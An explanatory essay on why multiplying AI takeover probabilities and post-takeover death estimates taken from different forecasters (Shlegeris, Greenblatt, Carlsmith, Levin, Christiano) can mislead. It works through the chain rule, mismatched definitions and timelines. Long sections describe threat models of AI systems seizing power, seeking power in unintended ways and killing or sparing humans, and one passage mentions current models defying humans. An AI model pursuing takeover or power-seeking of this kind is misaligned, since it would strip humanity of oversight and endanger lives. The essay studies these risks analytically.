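# Multiplying AI risk estimates taken from different people

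## What multiplying two people's forecasts claims

Forecasts of the danger from advanced AI often cover only part of the risk. One person estimates the probability of an AI takeover, in which AI systems that act against their developers' intentions gain effectively all power. Another estimates how many people would die if a takeover happened. A reader who wants the risk of death from AI can multiply the two figures. The result is a mixed product, one whose factors come from different people, and how useful it is depends on how compatible the two forecasts are.

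A 2026 exchange on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, provided both numbers for such a calculation. Vasco Grilo asked Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, for his best guess at the probability of human extinction in the next ten years. Shlegeris gave no extinction figure, but put AI takeover in that period at about 35%. He linked to *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a Redwood Research piece by his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, for what would happen afterwards, and said he mostly agreed with it. Greenblatt guesses there that if a takeover happens, around 50% of the people now alive die in expectation, and human extinction is around 25% likely. Grilo then asked Greenblatt what timeline he had in mind for the 50%, since the extinction figure covers 300 years, according to a footnote. Greenblatt answered that he was imagining most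 deaths within a few years, though full extinction might take considerably longer.

The tempting sums are these:

0.35 × 0.50 = 0.175, or 17.5%

0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875, or 8.75%

Nobody in the thread did this multiplication. The two products are arithmetic on the published figures, and neither Shlegeris nor Greenblatt has endorsed them.

The two products also measure different things. The 8.75% would be the probability of extinction by way of a takeover. The 17.5% is an expected share of deaths, which is the fraction of people who die in each outcome, averaged according to how probable each outcome is. An expected share of 50% after a takeover could mean that half of humanity certainly dies, that there is an even chance of everyone or no one dying, or any other mix of outcomes with the same average. With about 8 billion people alive, 17.5% is 1.4 billion expected deaths, and it is also the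 chance that a person with average exposure dies this way. Adding the two products would be a mistake, because Greenblatt's 50% already includes the people who die in the extinction cases.

### The chain rule

A figure like 35% for the chance of an AI takeover expresses a degree of belief, which philosophers call a credence, because there are no past takeovers from which to calculate a frequency. One way to interpret a credence is as a betting price. Someone with a 35% credence in a takeover considers 35 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the takeover happens.

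A person's credences should be consistent with each other. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew 2017) opens with two invented influenza experts, Amira and Benito. Amira has credence 0.5 that the next flu pandemic will come in 2019 and credence 0.1 that it won't. She is incoherent, because the two should sum to 1. She would be willing to sell two tickets for 60 cents in total, one paying a dollar if the pandemic comes in 2019 and the other paying a dollar if it doesn't, and would lose 40 cents whatever happened.

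The fit that matters for multiplying forecasts is between three quantities. The probability of A, written P(A), is how likely A is. The conditional probability P(B|A) is how likely B is, supposing that A happens. The joint probability P(A and B) is how likely it is that both happen. The chain rule connects them:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

Maria, a commuter, changes from a train to a bus. She thinks the train runs late on 30% of mornings, and that when it does, she misses the bus half the time. Out of 100 mornings, she expects 30 late trains, and she expects to miss the bus on 15 of those 30. Her joint probability for a late train and a missed bus is therefore 0.30 × 0.50 = 15%. Dividing 15 by 30 gives back the conditional probability of 50%. The chain rule is the definition of conditional probability, P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A), rearranged as a multiplication. It also works for averages.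 The expected share of people who die through a takeover equals the probability of a takeover times the expected share who die if one happens.

All three of Maria's numbers are her own probabilities. The usual notation doesn't show whose probability P is. With subscripts added, the rule for Shlegeris is P<sub>S</sub>(A and B) = P<sub>S</sub>(A) × P<sub>S</sub>(B|A), and the rule for Greenblatt is the same with G in place of S. Multiplying Shlegeris's first number by Greenblatt's second gives P<sub>S</sub>(A) × P<sub>G</sub>(B|A), and no theorem makes that equal to either man's joint probability.

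Even a single forecaster doesn't reliably follow the rule. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* points to the conjunction fallacy, a well-replicated finding in psychology that people, including experts, often rate two things happening together as more likely than one of them alone. In its worked example, a judge called "Chris" gives 0.6 to a conjunction and 0.0 to one of its parts. Someone else can point out this error to the forecaster, who can then revise one of the numbers. It's harder to say who should revise what when the numbers come from two people who disagree.

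### Two forecasters, one product

Suppose Tom rides the same train as Maria. He thinks it runs late on only 10% of mornings, but that when it does, something serious has usually broken and he misses the bus 80% of the time. His joint probability is 8%, against Maria's 15%. (These numbers, like the rest of the commuting example, are made up.)

| | Maria's chance of missing the bus if late (50%) | Tom's chance of missing the bus if late (80%) |
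|---|---|---|
| Maria's chance of a late train (30%) | 15% | 24% |
| Tom's chance of a late train (10%) | 5% | 8% |

A stranger who asks Maria about the train and Tom about the bus gets 24%, which is higher than either of them believes. Asking Tom about the train and Maria about the bus gives 5%, which is lower than either believes. Maria is thinking of many small delays, while Tom is thinking of a few bad breakdowns. The 24% would be right if bad breakdowns happened as often as Maria's small delays, but neither of them thinks they do.

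Checking the arithmetic won't reveal this, because any value of P(A) between 0 and 1 is consistent with any value of P(B|A) between 0 and 1. With 35% and 25%, for instance, the probabilities are 8.75% for takeover with extinction, 26.25% for takeover without extinction and 65% for no takeover, which sum to 100%. One person could coherently hold all of those beliefs, but the sum doesn't show whether anyone does.

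Other ways of combining two people's numbers can produce visible contradictions. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) treats the case in which several experts each submit coherent credences but the combined set may be incoherent. In an invented example, one forecaster puts takeover at 5% and another puts extinction through takeover at 10%. Each may be coherent alone, but the two numbers contradict each other because extinction through takeover can't be likelier than takeover. No such contradiction can appear when a reader takes a probability from one forecaster and a conditional probability from the other, however badly the two disagree about everything else.

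The forum exchange is a fairly mild case because Shlegeris said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt. His own figure for deaths after a takeover is therefore probably near 50%, though it could differ somewhat. If his expected share were 40%, his product would be 14%, and if it were 60%, his product would be 21% (both shares are illustrative). So 17.5% is a reasonable rough guess at what Shlegeris himself would say, provided the definitions and dates match. A reader who combines a takeover probability from one survey with a death toll from an unrelated essay has no such evidence of agreement.

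### What has to hold

The product of two people's forecasts is usable when both forecasters mean the same event by A, over the same period, and imagine roughly the same scenarios leading to it, and when the reader has some reason to trust each forecaster on the factor they supplied.

The event comes first because it links the two numbers. If Maria counts a train as late after five minutes and Tom only after an hour, then Tom's 80% is about a rarer and worse delay than Maria's 30%, and the product isn't the probability of any particular event. Takeover has the same problem. Greenblatt excludes cases where AIs acquire their power by trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deals. A forecaster who counts those cases as takeovers will have a higher P(A), part of which comes from outcomes that Greenblatt's 50% does not cover.

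The takeover and extinction forecasts also cover different periods. Shlegeris's 35% is for a takeover within ten years, while the 25% for extinction allows up to 300 years after the takeover. Their product, 8.75%, therefore doesn't answer Grilo's original question about the chance of extinction in the next ten years. Going by Greenblatt's numbers, that chance would have to be lower, since a takeover might come in year nine and extinction, if it came at all, might take much longer.

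Scenarios are harder to check, because forecasters rarely publish them in full. A conditional estimate is an average over the ways the event could happen, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is. Suppose takeovers come in a violent kind, in which 80% of people die, and a quiet kind, in which 20% do. A forecaster who thinks the two kinds equally likely will report an expected share of 50%. Now suppose the person who supplied the 35% thinks nine out of ten takeovers would be quiet. That person's expected share would be 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%, and the product falls from 17.5% to about 9%. The mixed product is therefore nearly twice as high as it should be, even if the two forecasters agree on the definition of takeover and on how deadly each kind is.

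Something like this could happen in the actual case. Greenblatt writes in his notes for Redwood Research that less powerful AIs would be more likely to kill a large share of people during a takeover, because they would find it harder to win without doing so. How powerful the AIs are presumably also affects whether they succeed in taking over at all. So both of a forecaster's numbers depend on how powerful they assume the AIs will be, and a reader who takes the two numbers from different people may be combining estimates that rest on different assumptions.

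The remaining reason to multiply different people's forecasts is trust in each person's knowledge of their own subject. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* notes that individual judges may find themselves unqualified to forecast particular events. An engineer may know how likely a dam is to fail but not how many people live in the valley below, while the local emergency planner knows the valley but not dam engineering. Multiplying the engineer's probability by the planner's casualty estimate is then better than asking either of them for the whole answer. The product is initially neither expert's belief, but someone who defers to each on their own subject can adopt it as their own belief, to defend or revise like any other. Pettigrew has this use in mind when he describes wanting to rely on Amira's and Benito's credences in forming our own.

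It's less clear that the takeover case divides up so neatly. Shlegeris and Greenblatt work at the same organisation on the same problems, and nobody has a track record on either factor. Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative. He also thinks that moderate disagreement about the death toll shouldn't much change what people do, which may be part of why he didn't work harder on the number. His 50% could still be a reasonable guess, but a reader who multiplies it by someone else's 35% and reports 17.5% is treating it as more precise than he did. It's also awkward to trust someone's view on what AIs would do to people after a takeover while ignoring their view on whether a takeover will happen, since both rest largely on how they expect AI systems to turn out.

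Even a product that passes all of these tests is smaller than the total risk of death from AI. Maria can miss her bus when the train is on time. If that happens on 10% of the 70 punctual mornings, it adds 7 missed buses per 100 mornings to the 15 that follow late trains, and her total is 22%. The general formula has a term for each route:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) + P(not A) × P(B|not A)

The product counts only deaths through takeover, the first term of the total risk. People could also die because someone used AI to make a biological weapon, or in a war that AI made more destructive, without any AI system taking power. Shlegeris called takeover "the main mechanism" behind his expectation of massive fatalities in the next decade, which implies that he sees others. Quoting the product as "the risk of death from AI" in effect sets the term for these other deaths to zero. If AI were expected to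 kill 4% of people given no takeover, a figure chosen only for illustration, that term would be 0.65 × 0.04 = 2.6%, and the total would be about 20% instead of 17.5%.

### Longer chains

Two factors are the simplest case. The same rule extends to any number of stages, as long as each probability supposes that all the earlier stages have happened:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

and so on for as many stages as the forecaster likes. The best-known example in this field is by Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written while he worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. He splits one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. The route runs through what he calls APS systems: AIs with advanced capability (they beat the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy), agentic planning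 (they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives) and strategic awareness (they understand what gaining power over humans would do for them). The last column below keeps a running product.

| Premise, supposing all those above it | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
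| Building ones that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

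Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%. He treats the product as a lower bound because a power-seeking catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, and he says he would add a percentage point or two for such scenarios. He holds the figures very loosely. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind that day.

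Because all six estimates are his own, Carlsmith could check them against each other. In an appendix, he divides the same argument into three premises and assigns them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. The 35% is a little lower than the corresponding 40% in the longer version because the shorter version no longer assumes strong incentives to build the systems, and without those incentives he expects fewer of the dangerous ones to look worth deploying. Only the person who holds the beliefs can make that kind of adjustment. If the six estimates came from six people, dividing the argument differently would require asking all six again.

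He also concedes that his premises are loosely worded, and that people who disagree about one of them may be interpreting it differently. His defence is that a single person working through the argument "can hold their own interpretations in mind". That seems right, but it applies only when one person estimates every premise. If one reader takes "strong incentives" to mean a profitable market and another takes it to mean an arms race, each can produce a sensible set of estimates, but the first reader's 80% for one premise shouldn't be multiplied by the second reader's 40% for another.

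Carlsmith says that his 65% for the first premise comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which the report doesn't argue for, and he encourages readers with different forecasts to substitute their own numbers. A reader today might well prefer 95%. If the other five factors stay the same, the product rises to about 7.5%. The event and deadline still match if the reader keeps his definition of an APS system and 2070, but the scenarios may differ, and changing one number in someone else's chain can make later numbers wrong even if they fit the original. In explaining his 40% for the third premise, about the difficulty of alignment, Carlsmith notes that "50 years is a long time to make progress". Someone who expects APS systems within a few years doesn't have those decades, and should probably raise the 40% as well as the 65%.

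Borrowed factors can also become outdated. In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith put his overall probability above 10%, at least double the original figure, but left the six separate probabilities at their 2021 values. Those multiply to 5%, so at least one of them no longer matches his view, and a reader who borrows one can't tell whether it is one that changed.

His chain also ends at existential catastrophe, with no estimate of deaths. A reader who wants one might take the 5.4% probability of permanent disempowerment by 2070, the running product after the fifth premise, and multiply it by Greenblatt's 50% to get 2.7%. Multiplying Shlegeris's 35% by the same 50% gave 17.5%, which is over six times as high and for a much nearer deadline. Carlsmith's later revision would close part of that gap. The rest is disagreement about how likely a takeover is, and Greenblatt's estimate can't help a reader choose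 between the two forecasts because it assumes a takeover has already happened.

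## How deaths after a takeover are estimated

Greenblatt's 50%, the second factor in the 17.5%, comes from about a dozen guesses, most of them about an AI's motives. He starts with a case he considers simple, in which AI systems hold effectively all power and have no reason at all to keep humans alive. He thinks everyone would then die, probably as a by-product of the AIs' industry. He then estimates how likely the AIs are to have such a reason, and how many people might die even if they do.

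Greenblatt gives three causes of death. AIs might kill people while taking or keeping power. Their industry might make Earth uninhabitable, for example by boiling the oceans or taking the planet apart for material. Or they might want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing. He counts it as a death if an AI rewires someone's brain without consent, so thoroughly that they become a very different person. He doesn't count people who agree to become software copies of their own brains, known as uploads.

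### What it costs an AI to spare people

Industrial expansion contributes the most to Greenblatt's estimate. He imagines AIs that spread through space and eventually control the resources of a great many galaxies. To keep humans alive through the early growth, they would have to build shelters and move people into them, or avoid wrecking the environment. In his notes for Redwood Research, he guesses that this would delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Because the universe is expanding, a delay would put some galaxies out of reach, but he estimates the loss at well under a billionth of all the resources the AIs will ever have. Keeping people only as uploads might reduce the loss to a trillionth.

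If keeping humans alive takes so few resources, a very weak motive is enough for an AI to do it. An AI might care a little about people because of preferences it picked up in training. Someone else who wanted humans to survive, such as an alien civilisation the AI meets later, might also reward it for sparing them. Greenblatt includes acausal trade here, in which two parties who can't communicate each do something the other wants because each predicts that the other will do likewise. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive of some kind. When a reader asked how much of this came from trade, he guessed 60%, with 40% from the AI's own preferences.

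A small motive could still fail to save anyone. The AI might be impatient, so that even a month's delay matters a lot to it. Several AIs might be in an industrial race, in which any one that stopped to protect people would fall behind. Or the AI might simply never get around to it, as human organisations rarely get around to their tiniest priorities. Greenblatt puts the chance of some such failure at about 20%, which gives

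0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or roughly 70%

for the chance that a small motive exists and suffices. He then adjusts this a little. There is perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs have a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of their resources, which would overcome most of the obstacles. That lowers the 20% to about 15% and raises the product to 72%. Some AIs might also not want to expand quickly at all. He ends up with a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

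Converting this into expected deaths takes two more guesses. Extinction contributes 15 percentage points. Greenblatt adds 7 points for the 10% chance that a large fraction of people die without extinction, which implies that about 70% of people die in those cases. He adds about 7 more for futures in which expansion kills a smaller fraction. The sum is 29%, which he rounds to 30%.

Greenblatt spends less time on the other causes. An AI might have strange preferences about humans because they feature so heavily in its training, or it might harm them to carry out a threat against someone who cares about them. He gives active motives an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction. The takeover itself could kill most people or almost no one. An AI with incomplete control might exterminate people to protect its position, and other AIs could kill many in failed attempts,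 perhaps with a pandemic, but an AI might also need human allies for a while. In the discussion under the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt said he was moderately persuaded by the observation that human coups usually kill a small fraction of a country's people. Other readers objected that coup leaders want a population to rule and an AI wouldn't. Greenblatt guesses that the takeover kills 25% of people in expectation, with a 5% chance of extinction, assuming that industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction.

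### Adding up the causes

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Expected share of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | about 30% |
| Active motives to kill | 4% | no figure (8% chance of many deaths) |
| The takeover itself, given no extinction from expansion | 5% | 25% |
| Greenblatt's total | about 25% | about 50% |

The extinction column adds up to 24%, which is slightly too high because adding the risks counts a future twice if two of the causes would each have killed everyone. If the causes were independent, the total would be 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 = 22.5%. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the guesses.

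For the expected share, Greenblatt takes the 25% chance of extinction and adds deaths in the other 75% of cases, where he thinks about 35% of people die:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51, or about 50%

He doesn't show where the 35% comes from, but combining his other figures gives nearly the same number. Leaving extinction aside, expansion kills about 16% of people on average (14 percentage points over 85% of cases), and the takeover kills about 21% (20 points over 95% of cases). Active motives might add 3%. If the three act independently, the fraction who survive is 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97 = 0.64, so 36% die.

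The arithmetic holds up, so any serious error is likely to be in the inputs. One reader accepted the general argument and disagreed with Greenblatt almost entirely over one number, the chance that an AI would care even a little. Greenblatt puts it at 85%, but the reader couldn't put it above 10–15%. At 15%, the chance that a small motive exists and suffices falls from about 70% to 12%. With Greenblatt's other figures unchanged, expected deaths rise from 50% to above 80%.

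The reader's reason also matters for anyone who borrows the 50%. Getting an AI to value humans for their own sake would require a lot of alignment work to go right, and if it had, the AI probably wouldn't have taken over. A takeover would therefore be evidence that the AI doesn't care about humans. Greenblatt replies to similar objections that a small preference of this kind is reasonably likely to appear even without serious alignment work beyond what is commercially useful. The 85% has to be a probability given takeover, so someone who thinks only very badly aligned AIs would take over should use a lower number.

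Greenblatt's inputs can also depend on each other. In a later comment, he put the chance that AIs intrinsically care enough at about 35%, and the chance that trade would give them enough incentive at about 75%. If those were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25 = 84%, close to the original 85%. But he agreed with a reader that the two are correlated, since evidence that kindness is rare would make both kind AIs and kind trading partners less likely. If AIs cared only in cases where trade would have protected people anyway, the total would be 75%. Even that may be too high, because he also assumed, in giving 75% for trade, that the AIs take acausal trade seriously and that nobody offers more for some other outcome.

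In the same comment, he raised his estimate of the chance that expansion would kill more than half of humanity, or do something similarly bad to them, from 25% to 35%. He also raised the chance that expansion would cause something effectively like extinction from 15% to 25%. He gave no new total there, but if his other figures stay the same, overall extinction rises to about a third and expected deaths to about 57%. The tempting calculation, multiplying that 57% by Shlegeris's 35% for takeover, would then give about 20% instead of 17.5%.

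### Whether an AI would care even slightly

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect nearly everyone to die. Soares set out part of the case in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), which deals with an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Such an AI could burn plants and animals for fuel. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, Earth would freeze. It would also have a reason to get rid of people who had just built one superintelligence and might build a rival. Greenblatt agrees that complete indifference would be fatal but disagrees with Soares about how likely it is. Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem.

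Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied under *But why would the AI kill us?* that the chance of billions of deaths after a takeover was more like 50% than 99%. He argued, as Greenblatt did later, that sparing humans would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources. He added that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that humanity would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, helping aliens or treating fictional characters well. Christiano saw no good reason to be confident that an AI would have no such minor concerns about the civilisation that created it. He thought several other causes of mass death were more likely than indifference. AIs at war with one another might take resources from humans to win, weak AIs might need threats or mass killing to take over, and some AIs might have a particular use for Earth, such as turning it into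 a giant data centre.

A critic in the discussion of the Redwood Research notes questioned whether an AI that cares slightly about people would spend a slight share of its resources on them. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents will buy only peaches, rather than fill 1% of the basket with apples. A billionth of the reachable universe might be an entire galaxy, and an AI that prefers a galaxy of its own projects to humanity's survival would likewise take the galaxy. Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI will give up a billionth of its resources however rich it is. He said that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The critic attributed that to a human insensitivity to scale, which a superintelligence would be unlikely to share.

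The estimate seems to depend mainly on how an AI's concern for people would work. If the AI sets aside a fixed share of its resources for people, survival is likely, because Greenblatt estimates that keeping them alive would take only a tiny share. If it compares each use of resources in absolute terms, Earth being a tiny fraction of the total doesn't make survival more likely. Greenblatt claims only that the first kind of concern is plausible and natural, and his evidence is mostly that humans have it. Humans are a single example, though most of what today's AIs learn from comes from humans.

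Soares and Yudkowsky also argue, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a weak preference for humans would mix with the AI's other preferences and come out distorted. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might edit them to suit itself, much as people who want to preserve nature might still remove its parasites. An AI that wanted people to get what they want might grant every wish until somebody wished for the destruction of humanity. Or it might count nearly all life forms as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They use these examples to illustrate how specific the AI's preferences would have to be to turn out well for humans, and don't predict any of them.

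Some of these futures are terrible but still have living people in them, so they lower the chance of a good future more than the chance of survival. The editing example does affect the death toll, because Greenblatt would also count people as killed if an AI kept only heavily edited versions of them. Soares likewise wrote that he wouldn't count it as sparing us if the AI built an "optimized" facsimile of humanity. He was less certain about stranger possibilities, and said he wasn't arguing with high confidence against humanity getting a small future in something like an alien zoo.

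Neither text gives a percentage for deaths after a takeover, so a reader who wants to use Soares and Yudkowsky's view in a multiplication has to supply one. For example, multiplying Shlegeris's takeover forecast by an illustrative 95% would mean that about 33% of people are expected to die.

### Levin's two peaks

John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt's notes in 2026, expects about 89% of people to die if there is a takeover. He thinks the death toll would probably be either fairly low or close to total.

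One of Levin's reasons is that humans would fight back. If people saw the oceans about to boil, they would resist desperately, and the AI would either lose or have to exterminate them to remove the threat. He finds it hard to see how an AI could kill billions and then leave the rest alone. He also thinks defences tend to hold until they suddenly fail. Hospitals keep pandemic deaths down until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. He adds that Greenblatt's cost calculations may not apply to the AIs that actually rebel, since current models that defy humans are often in an erratic or malicious state rather than following a sensible plan.

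He compares takeovers to airliner accidents. Most accidents kill nobody, and of those that kill anyone, about half kill everyone on board. Only crashes within a narrow range of speeds and angles kill around half the passengers. The comparison is suggestive, but passengers share one cabin and one impact, while humanity is spread over several continents with very different defences. Past wars and plagues have often killed a substantial minority of a population.

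Levin gives three probabilities for the effects of superintelligence in general:

- 29% that humanity goes extinct, or that only a tiny fraction survives in zoo-like conditions
- 8% that between 1% and 99% of people die
- 63% that less than 1% die

If half of people die on average in the 8% case, expected deaths are 29% + 4% = 33% of people. Dividing that by the 37% chance that more than 1% of people die gives 89%, so Levin appears to count only those outcomes as takeovers. If there were also a 10% chance of a takeover in which almost nobody died, the expected share of people killed in a takeover would be 33/47, or 70%. Levin presumably considers nearly bloodless takeovers rare. Greenblatt doesn't, and part of the gap between 89% and 50% comes from this rather than from how deadly each of them thinks a violent takeover would be.

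### Average deaths and the chance that most people die

In a set of best guesses published in 2023, Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for AIs that humans build and 7% for later AIs that those AIs build. He put the probability that most humans die because of a takeover at 11%. Dividing 11 by 22 gives 50%, which appears to match Greenblatt's estimate exactly. The division is slightly rough because the 11% counts only deaths within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, though Christiano said nearly all his takeover probability fell in those years too. He also warned that his numbers change from day to day, so an answer of 50% might become 66% the next day and 33% the day after.

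Christiano's 50% is the chance that more than half of humanity dies, given a takeover. Greenblatt's is the average fraction who die. With F for the fraction of people who die, Christiano's quantity is P(F > 1/2) and Greenblatt's is the expected value of F. They can differ a great deal, as three made-up forecasts with the same average show:

| Forecast, given a takeover | Chance that everyone dies | Chance that most people die | Expected share of deaths |
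|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds of everyone or no one dying | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% chance that everyone dies, otherwise a third of people die | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% chance that 55% of people die, otherwise 5% die | 0% | 90% | 50% |

A 50% chance that most people die is compatible with an average death toll anywhere from about 25% to 75% of people. The average is about 25% if barely more than half of people die in the bad cases and no one dies in the others. It is about 75% if everyone dies in the bad cases and half of people die in the others.

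The chance that most people die and the average fraction who die are close for a forecaster who expects takeovers to kill nearly everyone or hardly anyone. Christiano said his two estimates were fairly close. Greenblatt gives more weight to outcomes in between, so his could be further apart. In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he originally gave a 50% chance that a takeover kills more than 99% of people, and later revised this to perhaps 20%, with a 40% chance that it kills more than half. An average of 50% is consistent with that 40%, because a takeover that kills a third of humanity raises the average but not the chance that most people die.

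Multiplying Shlegeris's 35% by Christiano's 50% also gives 17.5%, but that would be the probability of a takeover in which most humans die. Someone planning for the collapse of civilisation may care more about this probability than about the expected share of humans who die.

Some forecasts don't supply either quantity. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers a point of no return after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass that point will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't eliminate humanity, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently limits human potential. If the 20% is treated as the chance of elimination, the other bad outcomes come to 0.8 × 0.3 = 24%, and elimination makes up 20/44, or 45%, of the total. This looks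 like an estimate of the chance of death given takeover, but the 24% also covers human dictatorships, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Alexander doesn't say how much of it is AI takeover, so his figures can't be used to estimate deaths given takeover.

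## When the two forecasts define their events differently

Multiplying P(A) by P(B|A) gives P(A and B) only if A is the same event both times. Two forecasters who both write "AI takeover" may mean different things, and many published figures are for events that only resemble a takeover, such as "permanent disempowerment" or "existential catastrophe". A commenter under *Existential risk from AI survey results*, who had been collecting such estimates in a database, warned that most of them "aren't directly comparable". One covered a single type of scenario before 2070, another the next hundred years, and a third only extinction caused by superintelligent AI.

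### What Greenblatt and Shlegeris mean by takeover

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt does not count power that AIs gain through honest trade as AI takeover. He also requires that no other group of humans control the AIs and that digital post-humans, such as uploads, not hold an appreciable share of the power. His definition therefore excludes a dictator's conquest of the world with obedient AIs and a standoff in which AIs hold half the power.

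Greenblatt's broad definition of death also includes people whom an AI uploads against their will, if they wouldn't accept the result on reflection. He counts extinction only if every human in the universe is dead in this sense, and he excludes cases where humans make an informed choice to die out or to turn themselves into something very inhuman. The 17.5% chance of dying therefore includes some people who would still be walking around with a rewired brain, though Greenblatt thinks such outcomes are unlikely. His definition of extinction is also stricter than the one behind Levin's 29%, which includes outcomes where humans survive in a zoo.

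Shlegeris didn't define takeover in the forum thread. He pointed to Greenblatt's notes on what would happen after one, so he may well have had a similar event in mind, but he didn't say so. In the same comment, he declined to answer another of Grilo's questions, about the time between two AI milestones, because he worried the answer "might depend substantially on finicky details" of the definitions. His 35% estimate could depend on such details too.

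### Correcting for a broader definition

Suppose the first forecaster's takeover is a broader event than the second's. Let r be the share of the broad event that also meets the narrow definition. If the first forecaster thinks that six in ten of the takeovers they have in mind would satisfy Greenblatt, r is 0.6. The other four in ten might be cases in which AIs buy up the economy in honest deals and end up with all the power. The expected share of people who die, given the broad event, is an average over the two kinds:

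P(death|broad) = r × P(death|narrow) + (1 − r) × P(death|rest)

Maria's total for missed buses came from the same rule, with late and punctual mornings in place of the two kinds of takeover. If 50% of people die in takeovers that meet Greenblatt's definition and 10% die in the rest (the 0.6 and the 10% are made up), the calculation is:

0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.34

0.35 × 0.34 = 0.119, or 11.9%

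The uncorrected product of 17.5% is almost 50% larger than the corrected one. The difference is P(broad) × (1 − r) × [P(death|narrow) − P(death|rest)], or 0.35 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 5.6 percentage points here. It is zero if the two definitions coincide or if the extra cases are as deadly as the narrow ones. The table shows the corrected product for other illustrative values.

| Share of the broad event that meets the narrow definition (r) | No one dies in the rest | 10% die in the rest | 30% die in the rest |
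|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15.8% | 16.1% | 16.8% |
| 0.6 | 10.5% | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| 0.3 | 5.3% | 7.7% | 12.6% |

A small mismatch between the definitions changes the result little, but a large one can cut it by more than half. The hardest input to find is probably the death rate in the cases that only one forecast counts. Greenblatt gives no estimate for the cases he excludes, and a forecaster who publishes only a headline probability doesn't show how it divides between types of cases.

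Some published accounts of how humans lose power fall outside Greenblatt's definition. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and governments without any abrupt takeover, as AI replaces human labour and thinking in each of them. A forecaster who counts the end of that process as a takeover is forecasting a broader event than Greenblatt, since much of the power might change hands through ordinary commerce.

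Carlsmith's event is also broader in one respect. His 5.4% probability is for permanent disempowerment by AIs that seek power in unintended ways, but he notes that such an AI could gain power mostly by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. If the AI keeps its side of those deals, Greenblatt wouldn't call the result a takeover. With the made-up inputs above, the earlier product of 2.7% for deaths by 2070 falls to 1.8%. Carlsmith's event is narrower in that the loss of power must be permanent, so the 5.4% excludes some takeovers in Greenblatt's sense, such as one that humans eventually reverse.

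When the first forecaster has the narrower definition, the product can come out too low. Say the 35% covers only takeovers by force, while the 50% is an average over all takeovers, of which 60% are by force and 40% are gentle takeovers that kill 10% of people. For the average to be 50%, the forceful ones must kill about 77%. Deaths through forceful takeovers are then 0.35 × 0.77, or 27% of people, and not 17.5%. Gentle takeovers, which the first forecaster left out, would add another 2 percentage points. (All of these inputs except the 35% and the 50% are illustrative.)

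### "Extinction or permanent disempowerment"

In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers working on AI safety and existential risk gave their probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Their median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95% and the middle half between 14% and 50%. This event is defined differently from the takeover in Shlegeris's forecast, so multiplying the 34% by Greenblatt's 50% does not independently support the 17.5% derived from that forecast, even though the result is 17%.

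The resemblance is accidental. The survey question doesn't mention AI. One respondent thought full extinction would be fairly hard to cause, and said most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Most of that person's estimate therefore covers risks that don't involve a takeover.

Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment is. One wouldn't count a future in which humanity's considered preferences still had a major influence, even if humans like those alive today no longer existed. Another took it to mean that humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived. A third put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but thought disempowerment might not make the future bad. A fourth found the term hard to define and wondered how much control most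 people have over their time even now.

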